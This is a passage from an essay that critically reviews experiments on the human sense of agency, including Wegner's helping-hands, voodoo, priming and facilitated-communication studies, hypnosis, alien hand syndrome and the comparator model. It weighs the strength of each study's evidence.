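This task avoids the problem of the shared board, because nobody can turn "blue" into "red" by pressing a key slightly differently. It also tests consistency, because some outcomes don't match, whereas the forced stops in I Spy always did. But participants really do press the key, and the only doubt is about what the press caused. The results therefore concern the feeling of having produced an effect, which could vary even if people always felt that they had willed the movement.

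Other research suggests that a cue can affect the sense of agency without any conscious thought. *From action intentions to action effects* describes an experiment by Wenke and colleagues in which people pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow. Just before it, the researchers showed another arrow that participants were unaware of. These hidden arrows affected how smoothly people selected their response, which changed their sense of agency even though the outcomes were equally predictable. The words in I Spy were easy to hear, but they too might have worked partly by making a stop on the swan feel smoother or more familiar. This effect would still depend on timing, but people would not need to interpret a conscious thought as the cause of their action.

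In the helping-hands studies, Wegner and his colleagues tested what happens when participants don't move, which none of these tasks shows. Participants kept their own arms still and watched someone else's arms move in their place.

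## Feeling in control of what one did not do

In *Vicarious Agency*, Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004) adapted an old party pantomime. The participant wore a smock, gloves and headphones and faced a full-length mirror, with both arms hanging out of sight under the smock. A helper in matching gloves stood directly behind and reached forward through the sleeves, so that the helper's arms appeared where the participant's should have been. The helper followed recorded instructions, such as to wave hello with the right hand or make the OK sign with both hands. Some participants heard the same instructions through their headphones.

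### Someone else's arms in the mirror

The first experiment used 33 pairs of strangers at the University of Virginia, with one member of each pair as the helper. Sixteen participants heard the 26 instructions and 17 heard nothing. Afterwards they rated how much they had felt they controlled the arms and how much they had felt they consciously willed the arms to move, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The two ratings combined averaged 3.00 for those who had heard the instructions and 2.05 for those who had not. Hearing the instructions had no detectable effect on whether the arms looked or felt like the participant's own.

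In the second experiment, with 137 Harvard students, some participants heard instructions that didn't match the movements. Their ratings of control averaged 1.77, about the same as the 1.74 of people who heard nothing, while those who heard the right instructions averaged 2.46. Hearing instructions therefore raised the ratings only when the words matched what the arms did. The main effect of the wrong instructions was that participants found the arms annoying.

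Wegner and colleagues also measured how well participants' skin conducted electricity, which rises with arousal and which participants could not easily adjust to please the researchers. The helper snapped a rubber band against one wrist before and after the series of movements. All three groups reacted similarly to the first snap. People who had heard the right instructions reacted about as strongly to the second, but the others reacted less strongly. The researchers suggested that the instructions had led people to empathise with the arms, but people who could follow what the arms were doing may instead have paid them more attention. People who reacted more strongly did not report more control (r = .05), so the measure gives the ratings little support.

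The third experiment, with 123 Harvard students, varied the timing:

| What the participant heard | Average rating of control (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Each instruction 3 seconds before the helper heard it | 2.55 |
| Each instruction at the same moment as the helper | 2.02 |
| Each instruction 3 seconds after the helper heard it | 1.71 |
| Nothing | 1.82 |

As the priority condition predicts, an instruction that arrived after the movement did not increase the feeling of control. But the condition in the second row, which had produced 3.00 and 2.46 in the earlier experiments, this time scored only 0.2 points higher than silence. Judging by the published averages and spreads, chance could easily produce a difference that small. The overall effect was clear only when Wegner and colleagues pooled all four groups that heard instructions in time (2.47) and compared them with the two that did not (1.76).

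In the earlier experiments, some participants had made small movements under the smock, and sensations from their own muscles might have produced the feeling of control. The researchers therefore also told one of those four groups to copy each movement slightly, and another to tap their legs whenever they heard an instruction. The copiers' average rating was 2.87, the highest in the experiment, and the tappers' was 2.32. Tapping should have abolished the effect if secret copying fully explained it, but the tappers still rated their control higher than people without advance instructions did. That difference narrowly missed significance (p = .06), so copying probably adds to the feeling but may not be necessary for it.

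Even the highest average in the three experiments, 3.00, was below the middle of the scale. Wegner and colleagues accepted that participants "no doubt knew" they could not control another person's arms, and thought participants had answered "as if" they could. They attributed the low ratings to exclusivity, since the arms' real owner was standing right behind the participant. They still regarded the answers as reports of a feeling, because participants judging soberly would all have answered 1. But people who play along with an absurd question may base their answers on whatever seems relevant, and those who heard the instructions had a good reason to choose a slightly higher number, because they had known what the arms would do next.

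### Hexes, free throws and football

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer named people's tendency to overestimate their influence over chance events the "illusion of control". In her best-known experiment, people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted much more money to sell it than people who had been given one, although both had the same chance of winning. Pronin, Wegner and colleagues (2006) noted in *Everyday Magical Powers* that nobody working on this illusion had measured whether people believe their thoughts have such influence, and they set out to measure it.

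Their first study had 36 participants, each of whom played a witch doctor opposite a confederate who played the victim. Both read an article on how a curse might harm someone through fear. For half the participants, the confederate was unremarkable. For the others, he arrived late, chewed gum with his mouth open, tossed a form at the bin and missed, and wore a T-shirt reading "Stupid people shouldn't breed". The participant spent a minute alone thinking about the victim, then stuck five pins in a doll bearing his name while he watched. The victim then reported a headache. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants who had met the rude victim rated their responsibility for the headache at 3.94, compared with 2.02 for those who had met the unremarkable one. They felt no guiltier, but they were more pleasantly surprised.

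Dislike of the victim alone might have produced this result, without any particular thoughts. In a follow-up, Pronin and colleagues therefore told 61 Harvard students what to think about a neutral victim. Those who thought about the worst that could happen to her averaged 3.94, against 2.76 for those who wondered what she might be like, and this time they did feel guiltier. The researchers excluded nine people who had seen through the deception and eight who had not thought as instructed. Excluding the second group weakens the study because it partly undoes the random assignment. People willing to think evil thoughts on request may also be more willing to accept blame.

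In the basketball study, a blindfolded confederate took eight shots with a toy ball and usually made five or six, because he could see through the blindfold. Before each shot, a "spectator" pictured either the ball dropping through the net or the shooter lifting a dumbbell. A second participant, the "witness", read the same instructions but did not have to picture anything. Participants rated how far the spectator's thoughts had influenced the shots, averaging 2.38 out of 7 when the spectator had pictured success and 1.63 when it was the dumbbell.

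The witnesses' ratings did not differ detectably from the spectators'. This suggests that the ratings measured a judgement about influence, because a witness has no feeling of authorship for someone else's thoughts. Pronin and colleagues took the result as evidence that people use the same kind of inference for themselves and for others. That fits Wegner's view that we infer when we have caused something, but the result does not show whether the spectators felt anything that the witnesses did not.

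The voodoo study's questions also conflated several things. Participants reported whether they felt they had caused the headache, whether their voodoo had affected it, and how much they had tried to do harm. Someone who detests the victim may truthfully report having tried harder. Wegner later pointed out that participants did not need to believe in magic to think they had caused the headache, since a curse might worry someone into one. By that reasoning, a participant who had glared at the victim while jabbing the doll could sensibly accept more of the blame.

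Two further studies tested the idea at real games. In one, 67 spectators at a match between Princeton and Harvard wrote down beforehand either how each leading Princeton player could contribute or how to recognise him in a crowd. During a time-out more than half an hour later, they rated their influence on the players on a scale that went up to 6, where 2 meant "very slightly". Those who had written about contributions averaged 2.24, and the others 1.57. Half an hour is far beyond Wegner and Wheatley's thirty-second limit, so the theory can explain the result only if similar thoughts came back during play.

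The other study surveyed 58 people who had just watched the Super Bowl on television at Princeton. Those who said they had thought more about the game felt more responsible for its outcome (r = .40). This held for fans of both the losing and winning teams, so people were not just taking credit for good news. But the study did not manipulate how much people thought about the game, and keen fans may both think more about it and be more willing to say that they "tried to influence" it.

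Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Pronin and colleagues replied that the comparison groups heard the same cover story and answered the same questions, yet mostly denied responsibility. This reply is only partly convincing, because in a study supposedly about how spectators affect athletes, people who pictured successful shots could easily see what effect their thoughts were meant to have, unlike those who pictured a dumbbell. The researchers conceded that their procedure probably gave people permission to express a feeling they would normally dismiss, and that participants were "loath to use the top half of our scales".

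### A flash before the stop

In *On the inference of personal authorship*, Aarts, Custers and Wegner (2005) put people in a situation where they could reasonably be unsure what they had done. Two grey squares, one belonging to the participant and the other to the computer, raced in opposite directions around a path of eight tiles on a screen. When the word "stop" appeared, both squares vanished and the participant pressed a key. One tile then turned black, supposedly to show where one of the two squares had stopped. The participant rated whether the square was theirs, from 1 ("not at all me") to 10 ("absolutely me"). In fact, the program had chosen the tile in advance.

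On some trials, that tile flashed black for 34 milliseconds just before the word "stop". The second experiment mixed trials with and without a flash, and its 50 students gave average ratings of 5.56 after a flash and 4.19 without one. For half of these students the flash lasted 68 milliseconds instead, and the effect was about as large. In the third experiment, 44 students gave average ratings of 5.27 after a flash and 3.95 without one.

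This design addresses the objection that people who heard "swan" in I Spy may have decided to stop on the swan. In the third experiment, Aarts and colleagues varied how far the participant's square would have had to travel to reach the flashed tile. Anyone aiming for the tile would have needed to press the key earlier on some trials and later on others, but the flash had no detectable effect on when people pressed. The flash seems to have changed their judgement without giving them a goal.

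The flash did not convince people that they had stopped the square, however. The middle of the scale is 5.5, so people leaned towards thinking the computer had stopped it when there was no flash, and were roughly undecided when there was one.

If participants really did not see the flash, the result is also a problem for Wegner's theory, which relies on conscious thoughts. Aarts and colleagues suggested that the mind may instead register a match between the flashed position and the final one, much as something seems familiar when it is easy to process. The person would still be inferring authorship, but not from a thought they were aware of.

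### Whether unseen primes hold up

The evidence that people did not see the flash is thin. Aarts and colleagues asked them afterwards whether they had noticed anything special, and nobody shown the 34-millisecond flash mentioned it. But only 10 of the 23 people in the 68-millisecond group mentioned it, and the researchers thought that more of that group had probably been aware of it. Some people in the 34-millisecond group may therefore also have seen the flash without mentioning it.

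As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of this exact task, and there seems to be no meta-analysis of unseen primes and authorship. Wegner reported that the effect also appeared in people with depression, but he and Aarts did that research too. Related experiments have given mixed results. In *You should read this!* (2013), the word "left" or "right" appeared before people pressed a left or right button to produce a tone. When they could not consciously see the word, they felt more responsible for the tone if the word matched the button they pressed. When they could see it, a matching word made them feel less responsible, perhaps because it looked like an order and so provided a rival cause. However, Sidarus and colleagues (2017) describe other research in which visible primes worked in the same direction as hidden ones.

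*Modulation of Reaction Times and Sense of Agency via Subliminal Priming* reports no detectable effect of hidden primes on ratings of control (p = .36), either in people with functional movement disorders, which structural damage does not explain, or in a comparison group. The study had only 38 participants, so it could have missed a small effect. These experiments also primed the movement, whereas Aarts and his colleagues primed its result, so they test the flashing-tile finding only indirectly.

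Some researchers have primed the result and only afterwards used a visibility test to sort participants by whether they had seen the primes. Such tests are imprecise, so a few people who did see the primes will score badly and be classed as "unaware", which can make it look as if unseen primes had worked. A later team repeated a task of this kind but adjusted the display for each person beforehand. Matching words raised ratings of control only if people could see them, and picture primes made no difference to the ratings whether people saw them or not.

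Research on unconscious priming has a poor replication record more generally. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) describes two experiments of 30 people each in which words about old age seemed to make students walk much more slowly, a result later researchers failed to reproduce. Tal and Mudrik (2024) could not reproduce a finding that people follow an unseen instruction to add two unseen digits. Neither effect has much to do with authorship, but both failures are reasons to distrust striking results from small samples. Aarts and his colleagues found their effect three times in a row, which makes a fluke less likely. The weaker part of their claim is that the effect occurs without awareness.

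Conscious thoughts may also affect the feeling of authorship differently from primes. In the first marker experiment, telling people to aim for a tile raised their ratings about as much as flashing it. But in *Abnormalities in the experience of self-agency in schizophrenia*, Renes, van der Weiden and colleagues describe earlier research in which people with schizophrenia felt agency over an outcome that matched their goal, but not over one that matched only a prime. If that difference is real, a goal does more than bring an outcome to mind.

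### Claiming a partner's answers

In *The Eureka Error*, Preston and Wegner (2007) examined effort as a different clue to authorship. Solving a problem usually feels effortful until the answer comes, and then the effort drops. They reasoned that if something unrelated produced the same pattern of effort, people might mistake another person's answer for their own.

Twenty-six women at Harvard took turns with a partner solving anagrams such as OLCKC. Each anagram appeared on both partners' screens for four seconds, followed by the solution. The women squeezed a handgrip whenever a red dot appeared. In a surprise memory test afterwards, they sometimes misremembered a partner's anagram as one they had solved on their own turn. This happened with 10.5 per cent of the partner's anagrams when they had squeezed during the problem and let go at the solution, compared with 6.2 per cent when they hadn't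 squeezed at all, 5.0 per cent when they had squeezed only during the solution, and 2.8 per cent when they had squeezed throughout. Distraction would not produce this pattern, because squeezing throughout was the most distracting and led to the fewest false claims.

In another experiment, 51 students read the anagrams and solutions in either clear black type or faint yellow type. The rate of false claims was 8.8 per cent when a yellow anagram had a black solution, against about 6 per cent for the other combinations. Preston and Wegner then tested whether people could discount the misleading effort. When participants had to name the colour of the type after every anagram, the effect disappeared. A general warning at the start made participants more cautious about claiming any answer, but they still made more false claims when a yellow anagram had a black solution.

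These experiments are some of the better evidence that people infer authorship from clues, because nobody asked participants how much control they felt, and none of those questioned in the handgrip experiment guessed its purpose. They also support Wegner's later account, in which people infer authorship from evidence besides their thoughts. However, the errors were rare. They also appeared in memory several minutes later, so the experiments do not show what people felt when the answer came up. Participants could also see their partner's anagrams and may have solved some silently. In those cases, they would have been wrong about whose turn it was but right that they had found the answer.

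### The magician's forced card

Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, worked independently of Wegner's group and did not prime participants with a thought. They used a simple card trick called the Criss-Cross force. The spectator cuts the deck anywhere. The magician lays the bottom pile crosswise on the top one, pauses, then lifts it off and points to the card underneath as the one the spectator cut to. That card was on top of the deck from the start, so the cut made no difference.

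In a university café, 60 people cut the deck. Half received the forced card and half received the card they had cut to. Only two of the 30 who received the forced card realised it had been forced. The two groups rated their control over the card similarly, averaging 46.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. The results were about 3.8 times as likely if the groups did not differ than if they did, which is moderate evidence that people could not tell whether their cut had determined the card.

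Pailhès and Kuhn found that leaving out the pause and the distraction during it made no detectable difference, although the magicians they surveyed thought the trick depended mainly on these. Even with large numbers on the backs of the cards, only 5 of 30 people saw through it. When the experimenter left out the cross and pointed to the original top card, 14 of 30 did. Most participants seem to have expected to get the card they cut to, and to have remembered the events accordingly.

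The trick supports Wegner's general point that people can be wrong about what their actions have caused, and may feel no difference when they are. It does not test his three conditions. Participants knew they had cut the deck, so their mistake was about what happened to the cards afterwards. Neither group had much control in the ordinary sense, because nobody could see which card they were cutting to. Several people gave low ratings for that reason, or because the experimenter had told them which card to take.

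### How strong the effect is

The studies of thoughts and primes used different scales. Here their averages are converted so that 0 is the lowest possible rating and 100 the highest:

| Study | Without a matching thought or prime | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Wegner and colleagues, arms, experiment 1 | 18 | 33 |
| Arms, experiment 2 (silence as the comparison) | 12 | 24 |
| Arms, experiment 3 (pooled groups) | 13 | 25 |
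| Pronin and colleagues, rude victim | 13 | 37 |
| Instructed evil thoughts | 22 | 37 |
| Basketball shooter | 11 | 23 |
| Fans at the match | 11 | 25 |
| Aarts and colleagues, marker, experiment 2 | 35 | 51 |
| Marker, experiment 3 | 33 | 47 |

Bringing an outcome to mind beforehand raised reported control or influence in every row, usually by 12 to 16 points. This reasonably supports the claim that people treat such thoughts as evidence that they caused the outcome, at least when they can notice the thoughts. But only one average reached the middle of its scale. It came from the marker task, where participants had really pressed a key and could not know whose square had stopped.

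For a full illusion of having acted, people watching the helper's arms would have to feel roughly as they do when they wave their own. Nobody measured this, because none of the three helping-hands experiments had people move their own arms in the mirror and rate that on the same scale. An average near 25 could mean that most people felt a faint version of ordinary control, that a few felt a strong one, or that many felt none and raised their ratings a little because they had known what was coming.

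## Acting without feeling that one did it

The helping-hands and voodoo studies tested whether people would feel responsible for things they had not caused. Wegner was just as interested in the opposite mistake, doing something that looks voluntary without feeling that one willed it. One of his main examples of such automatisms came from a method of helping disabled people to type.

### Facilitated communication

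The teacher Rosemary Crossley devised facilitated communication for people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions that make it hard to communicate. A trained facilitator held the person's hand at a keyboard and steadied the typing finger, but was not supposed to influence what the person typed. With this help, people who had never spoken seemed to write sentences and even long reports.

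Tests showed that the messages came largely from the facilitators. In one study, each member of the pair heard separate questions through headphones, and the typed answers matched the facilitators' questions. In others, researchers showed the disabled person an object while the facilitator was away, and the pair could not describe it afterwards. Yet hundreds of facilitators were convinced that the other person was writing, and Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow thought it unlikely, in *Clever Hands* (2003), that so many were lying.

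The paper's title, "Clever Hands", refers to Clever Hans, a horse that in 1904 appeared to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans was responding to the movements of his trainer, Wilhelm von Osten, who leaned forward after each question and straightened up when Hans reached the right number. Von Osten denied having any influence, even after investigators explained it to him.

Facilitators can become convinced after little training that the other person is the one communicating. For *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues (1998) had 40 college students watch a commercial training video and then facilitate for a confederate, who they were told was developmentally disabled and unable to speak. All 40 credited her with at least part of what they typed, and most credited her with all of it. But 89 per cent gave answers that matched information they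 had received themselves, most of which she didn't know.

### Reading a partner's fingers

Wegner and colleagues wanted to know why facilitators type sensible answers when they are trying to contribute nothing, and why they attribute those answers to someone else. They first asked 64 Harvard students to answer yes/no questions at random. The students still gave the correct answer to 82 per cent of the easy questions, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and to 54 per cent of the hard ones. In a second experiment, a $50 prize for the most random answers made no detectable difference.

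The researchers thought people's knowledge was guiding their answers against their intentions, but some participants may simply have answered the questions. Travellers at a Boston railway station got 90 per cent of the easy ones right, while a class that first spent five minutes discussing how to be random got only 64 per cent. The Harvard students also had a fair idea of what they were doing, since they guessed that they had got 70 per cent of all the questions right and the true figure was 74 per cent.

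The next experiment was closer to facilitated communication. Each of 19 students at the University of Virginia put two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and a confederate rested two fingers on top. The experimenter told the student to feel for tiny movements in the confederate's fingers and press whichever key the confederate wanted to press, instead of giving their own answers. Both wore headphones, but only the student heard the 50 questions.

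In 1999, Wegner and Wheatley reported early figures from this research, in which participants answered 87 per cent of the easy questions correctly and credited the confederate with 37 per cent of the influence on the answers. The published experiment has nearly the same figures, 87 and 36 per cent, but the 1999 description of them is too strong. Wegner and Wheatley wrote that participants lacked "a strong sense of willfully having done so", whereas the students on average gave themselves nearly two-thirds of the credit, and 13 of the 19 thought they had influenced the answers more than the confederate had.

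Even the 36 per cent may be partly correct. The students rated influence over all 50 questions together, and half of these were about the confederate's own life, such as "Are you a vegetarian?" A student who guessed from the confederate's clothes or manner would be right to say that the confederate had influenced the answer. On the easy questions, the best guess about what another student would answer is the correct answer. Students who assumed that the confederate knew the answers got more of them right (r = .61).

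Wegner and colleagues addressed part of this problem in an experiment with 66 students. They told some students that the confederate would hear the questions only subliminally, too quietly to be aware of them. These students still answered the easy questions correctly about as often as the others. But they tended to assume that the confederate knew the answers, rating this 5.7 on a 9-point scale, so they may still have been answering as they thought the confederate would.

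The same experiment produced better evidence about how people assign credit. Before the task, half the students watched a video that presented facilitated communication as an accepted innovation, and half watched one that debunked it. Students who saw the favourable video credited the confederate with 41 per cent of the influence, compared with 24 per cent among those who saw the debunking video, although the two groups were about equally accurate. They were also more likely to say that they had felt a pulse in the other person's finger just before responding. This supports the exclusivity condition, because students took less credit themselves when the confederate seemed a more plausible cause.

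Touch may have contributed too. A student who moves slightly towards a key also moves the fingers resting on top, and could mistake this for a signal. In a further experiment, students who touched the confederate gave away 43 per cent of the credit, while those who sat nearby without touching and tried to sense the answers by empathy gave away 32 per cent. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = .06).

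### Tables, pendulums and dowsing rods

In the mid-nineteenth century, spiritualists in Europe and the United States sat with their hands on a table and waited for a spirit to move it. The table often moved, sometimes turning so fast that the sitters could barely keep up. The physiologist William Carpenter wrote that most of the sitters were fully convinced they were exerting no force. In 1853 the physicist Michael Faraday placed force-measuring devices between the sitters' hands and the table and found that their hands were moving it.

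The sitters had thought of the table moving before it did, and it moved as they had hoped, so priority and consistency both held. Exclusivity failed because each sitter could credit the movement to the others at the table or to the spirit.

When people hold a pendulum, such as a weight on a chain, it tends to swing in the way they expect, and they often feel that it is moving by itself. Wegner and Wheatley explained this as a failure of consistency, meaning that the movement doesn't seem to match an earlier thought. Moving the hand one way sends the weight the other way, so people have trouble connecting the swing with anything they meant to do. Wegner and Wheatley explained dowsing, in which people search for water with a forked stick, in the same way. Evon Vogt and Ray Hyman observed in 1959 that dowsers bring their wrists slightly together or apart, which puts pressure on the stick until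 its point suddenly swings up or down. The dowser can't find an earlier thought that matches such a large movement, and concludes that something else caused it.

But someone who expects the pendulum to swing in a circle, and sees it do so, has had a thought that matches what happened. Wegner and Wheatley counted this kind of match as consistency in I Spy, where participants heard the word "swan" and the cursor stopped on a swan. For the pendulum, they instead compared the person's thoughts with the hand's movements. Unless the theory specifies whether a thought must match the movement or its result, it can explain after the fact either why someone felt they acted or why they didn't.

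The pendulum is also a doubtful example of a voluntary action. Wegner found that it was especially likely to swing in a particular direction when people were trying to keep it from swinging that way. He and Wheatley had borrowed a definition that counts an action as voluntary if instruction or reward can start or stop it. Instructions seem able to start these movements but not to stop them.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie made the related objection that Ouija boards and similar devices add up small movements, each too slight for the person to notice. If so, the sitters at a table did not feel that they were pushing because they could not perceive each push, and we can learn little from their case about actions people can plainly perceive. Wegner's best answer is facilitated communication. Typing a sentence takes a long series of choices, and Wegner and colleagues doubted that tiny unintended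 movements could explain it.

### Removing the thought or adding a rival

If the feeling of will depends on noticing a thought before an action, people should feel less of it when they keep the thought out of mind. Wegner and Erskine (2003), in *Voluntary involuntariness*, tested this with 24 Harvard students, who did nine simple tasks such as lifting a brick, winding thread onto a spool and rolling clay into a ball. For three tasks, the students tried not to think about their intention to do them. For another three they concentrated on the intention, and for the remaining three they just observed their thoughts. They rated each task from 1 ("it felt like it just happened") to 9 ("it felt like I did it on purpose, intentionally").

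The average rating was 5.03 when people suppressed the thought, 5.83 when they observed their thoughts and 6.28 when they concentrated on the intention. These averages exclude an anagram task, which people rated as highly intentional whatever their instructions. The average for suppressing was significantly lower than the other two.

Later the students repeated all the tasks with no instructions about their thoughts, and the averages ranged from 4.93 to 5.50. The tasks therefore felt about as intentional when students suppressed the intention as when they repeated them without instructions. Perhaps suppression barely reduced the feeling of intention, and observing or concentrating increased it. Repetition may also have made the tasks feel more routine, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it makes it hard to say that suppression turned ordinary actions into automatisms.

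Wegner and Erskine acknowledged that participants could easily have guessed the purpose of the instructions. They argued that hypnotists and spirit guides put people under similar pressure, so such expectations may contribute to involuntariness outside the laboratory too. This helps explain why people report that an action just happened, but not whether they actually feel that it did.

Betsy Sparrow and Wegner introduced another possible cause of people's actions without manipulating their thoughts. Participants used a conductor's baton to tap the letters of the alphabet in order along a path through a maze, one letter for each click of a metronome. According to Wegner, they felt less authorship when the experimenter looked or pointed one letter ahead of them, and more when the experimenter was one letter behind. He did not give the size of these effects.

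Since the participants knew the alphabet and didn't need the experimenter's help, the result suggests that people can feel less authorship of their actions just because someone else seems to be leading. It is easier to interpret than the finger-reading result because the participants were clearly doing the tapping and nobody asked them to act on another person's behalf. But they could still have thought a question about authorship was about who was setting the sequence.

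Wegner used the same idea to explain the psychologist Stanley Milgram's *agentic shift*. In Milgram's obedience experiments, participants believed that they were giving another person electric shocks for wrong answers, and many continued even when he seemed to be in grave danger. Milgram thought that a person who obeys an authority comes to see himself as "an agent for executing the wishes of another person". Wegner thought the experimenter's commands were a rival cause that reduced the participants' sense of will. But Milgram's participants disclaimed responsibility for the harm, and people can do that while still fully feeling that they pressed the switch. Some may also have been making excuses.

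### Hypnosis

A hypnotist may tell someone to hold out an arm, then repeat that it is growing heavy and being pulled towards the ground. The arm often sinks, and many people say they didn't move it. Wegner found this more puzzling than cases where people don't know what their hand is about to do, because the hypnotised person has a clear idea of the movement before it happens.

Wegner and Wheatley suggested that exclusivity, the sense that one's own thought is the only cause of an action, fails in hypnosis. The hypnotist begins with easy instructions, such as "close your eyes", and the person thinks of each action and then does it. After several rounds, the person's own thoughts may seem only to repeat the hypnotist's words. People also tend to give more weight to earlier events in a causal chain than to later ones, so they may attribute the movement to the suggestion and overlook the thought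 that came between.

The psychologist John Kihlstrom denied that hypnotised people feel they have handed control to the hypnotist. In his experience, they say their arm moves by itself but still regard the movement as their own. This is a problem for Wegner and Wheatley's explanation, because if the hypnotist seemed to be the rival cause, people should say the hypnotist moved the arm. Wegner could reply that the suggestion only has to make people's own thought look like a weaker cause. Wegner also noted that the thought is usually an expectation ("my arm will fall") rather than an intention ("I will lower my arm"). That difference might explain the missing feeling without any rival cause, but Wegner and Wheatley's theory treats intentions and expectations alike.

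Kihlstrom agreed that the actions themselves are voluntary. He cited experiments on posthypnotic suggestion, in which people respond to a cue after the session has ended. Whether they responded depended on the setting of the cue, and responding used mental capacity, neither of which would be true of a reflex. This makes hypnosis a better example of an automatism than the pendulum. The main uncertainty is whether people sincerely feel that the action is involuntary. Some researchers have suggested that people say so partly to convince others that they are really hypnotised, and may sometimes convince themselves.

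The hypnosis researchers Irving Kirsch and Steven Jay Lynn agreed with Wegner that people interpret their actions as voluntary or involuntary, and had proposed something similar in 1995. But they thought he exaggerated how much control people lose. Hypnotised people can easily stop responding when they want to, and they often imagine the suggested movement on purpose to help it along. Kirsch and Lynn also pointed out that up to 90 per cent of people respond to at least some suggestions, and that the same suggestions often work without hypnosis.

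Wegner also proposed that people under hypnosis try not to make the suggested movement deliberately, and that this effort makes the movement more likely, just as trying not to think of a white bear brings it to mind. If so, distracting them should strengthen their response, because distraction weakens such efforts at control. In an experiment, distraction weakened the response. Kirsch and Lynn rejected Wegner's explanation but thought the result fitted his broader view, since distraction also weakens ordinary voluntary actions.

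### Alien control in schizophrenia

Some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force is controlling their movements, even trivial ones. Wegner and Wheatley suggested that these people lack a clear thought of what they are doing while they do it, so the condition of consistency is not met. They cited a study by Chris Frith and John Done in which people played a video game that sometimes hid the results of their movements. Patients who reported outside control were worse at correcting their errors than patients who did not.

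Frith later used such patients as evidence against the theory. With Johannes Schultz and Natalie Sebanz, he argued that people with delusions of control intend a movement, make the movement they intended, and have no obvious reason to doubt who is making it. All three of Wegner's conditions hold, yet the action doesn't feel like theirs, so they concluded that the conditions are not enough to produce the feeling of will. They thought these patients lack part of the normal feeling of being in control, which is knowing what is about to happen while being barely aware of the sensations the movement produces.

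Wegner could reply that his theory requires an intention to be in mind at the moment of acting, and that one formed beforehand may not be. The video-game results are compatible with this, but they measure how well people correct errors, not what they are thinking. He could also accept, as his later account allows, that authorship processing depends partly on how a movement feels. A person could then have the right thought at the right time and still not feel that they acted.

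### The alien hand

In alien hand syndrome, which usually follows brain damage, one of a person's hands seems to act on its own. Wegner described a man, reported by Banks and colleagues in 1989, whose left hand made a move he did not want during a game of draughts. He corrected it with his right hand, but to his frustration the left hand repeated the move. When he turned the pages of a book with one hand, the other tried to close it. While he shaved with his right hand, his left unzipped his jacket. When he tried to soap a washcloth, his left hand kept putting the soap back in the dish.

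Wegner and Wheatley counted such movements as voluntary actions that people perform without any feeling of will. The man's thoughts did not match what his left hand did, so their theory correctly predicts that he would not feel he had made the movements. But almost any theory would predict this, since he did not want them and could not stop them. For the same reasons, it is doubtful that they were voluntary by Wegner and Wheatley's own definition.

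The neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen thought that Wegner had misunderstood the condition called "alien hand". Bogen introduced the term in 1979 for patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. In these patients the right hemisphere mainly controls the left hand, while the left hemisphere usually controls speech. When such a patient says "I didn't do that", the statement may be true of the speaking hemisphere, because the other hemisphere may have intended the action.

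Bogen also objected to Wegner's use of research by Michael Gazzaniga, who found that the left hemisphere makes up explanations for things the right hemisphere has done. Wegner took this to mean that the left hemisphere invents intentions. Bogen replied that Gazzaniga had always held that the right hemisphere can act independently, and that Roger Sperry, a pioneer of split-brain research, had described it as capable of willing. He added that damage to the frontal lobe can also cause an alien hand, by disconnecting the areas that produce speech from those that produce the hand's actions.

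Wegner can answer that his theory is about the feeling a person reports, and that a speaking hemisphere with no access to the other's intentions must judge from what it can observe. That answer keeps the theory consistent with split-brain cases, but it makes those cases much weaker evidence for the theory. If the right hemisphere both intended the movement and felt that it was acting, the feeling was present but the patient couldn't report it.

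Ainslie extended this point to dissociation and probably hypnosis, where he thought motives rather than surgery keep part of the mind from noticing what another part has decided. He also distinguished three functions of the will: starting a movement, keeping to a resolution, and connecting an action with one's idea of oneself. In his view, Wegner's cases disturb only the third. People who feel possessed by a spirit still start actions and carry out plans, and Ainslie argued that they could not do so without an accurate sense of both.

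Wegner's strongest evidence against Ainslie comes from people with no brain injury or sign of a divided mind. The students in the finger-reading experiments pressed keys deliberately, with movements large enough to notice, yet almost all of them gave some of the credit to someone who had contributed nothing to the factual answers. However, the researchers asked who had influenced the answers, not who had pressed the keys. Ainslie could accept that people often misjudge where an answer came from and still hold that they know when they have started to move a finger.

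## What signals from the moving body add

Ainslie could maintain that people know when they have started to move a finger. If so, they presumably learn it from the system that moves the finger. Wegner's original theory gives that system no direct part in producing the feeling of will, while the comparator model, the main rival theory, attributes the feeling mostly to that system. Chris Frith and others took the model from research on how the brain controls movement and used it to explain the sense of agency.

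### From command to comparison

Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, sets out the model step by step. For the hall light, the steps would be:

1. You have a goal, which is to get your finger onto the switch.
2. Your motor system works out a command that should achieve the goal and sends it to the muscles.
3. A copy of the command, the *efference copy*, goes to a process that predicts where your arm will be and what the movement will feel like.
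4. Your arm moves, and your eyes, skin and muscles send back signals about what happened.
5. Your brain compares the predicted result with the sensed one. If they match, you feel that you made the movement. If they don't, you lack that feeling.

The brain can also compare the prediction with the goal and correct a bad command before the arm moves off course. Feedback from the senses would arrive too late for this.

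None of this requires a conscious thought about the action, so the model can account for Zuriff's walk to work. Every step comes with its own prediction, whether or not he is thinking about walking. The model also explains why the feeling of control is usually so faint, since there is little to notice when a movement goes as predicted.

Tickling is the best-known example. Frith (2013), in *The psychology of volition*, explains that people can't tickle themselves because the brain predicts the touch, which weakens the sensation. Even a small distortion of the touch brings the tickle back. This is good evidence that predictions affect what people feel on their skin, but less direct evidence about agency, since someone whose own touch arrives slightly distorted may still know who is doing the tickling.

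The model could also explain alien control in schizophrenia. If the prediction is faulty, even an intended movement will feel unexpected. Moore quotes a patient who watched his fingers pick up a pen and said, "What they do is nothing to do with me." In an early experiment that Moore describes, patients and healthy people moved a gloved hand out of sight while a screen showed either that hand or an experimenter's. When the experimenter made the same movement, patients were wrong about whose hand it was more often than healthy people, especially if they had experiences of outside control. In another experiment, patients needed longer delays or larger distortions than healthy people to notice that the hand on the screen did not match their own.

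However, the patients mistook movements that were not theirs for their own, which is the opposite of the error in delusions of control, where people disown movements they made. An unreliable prediction could cause both errors, by hiding real mismatches and creating false ones, but these experiments show only the error the patients made.

### What the model leaves out

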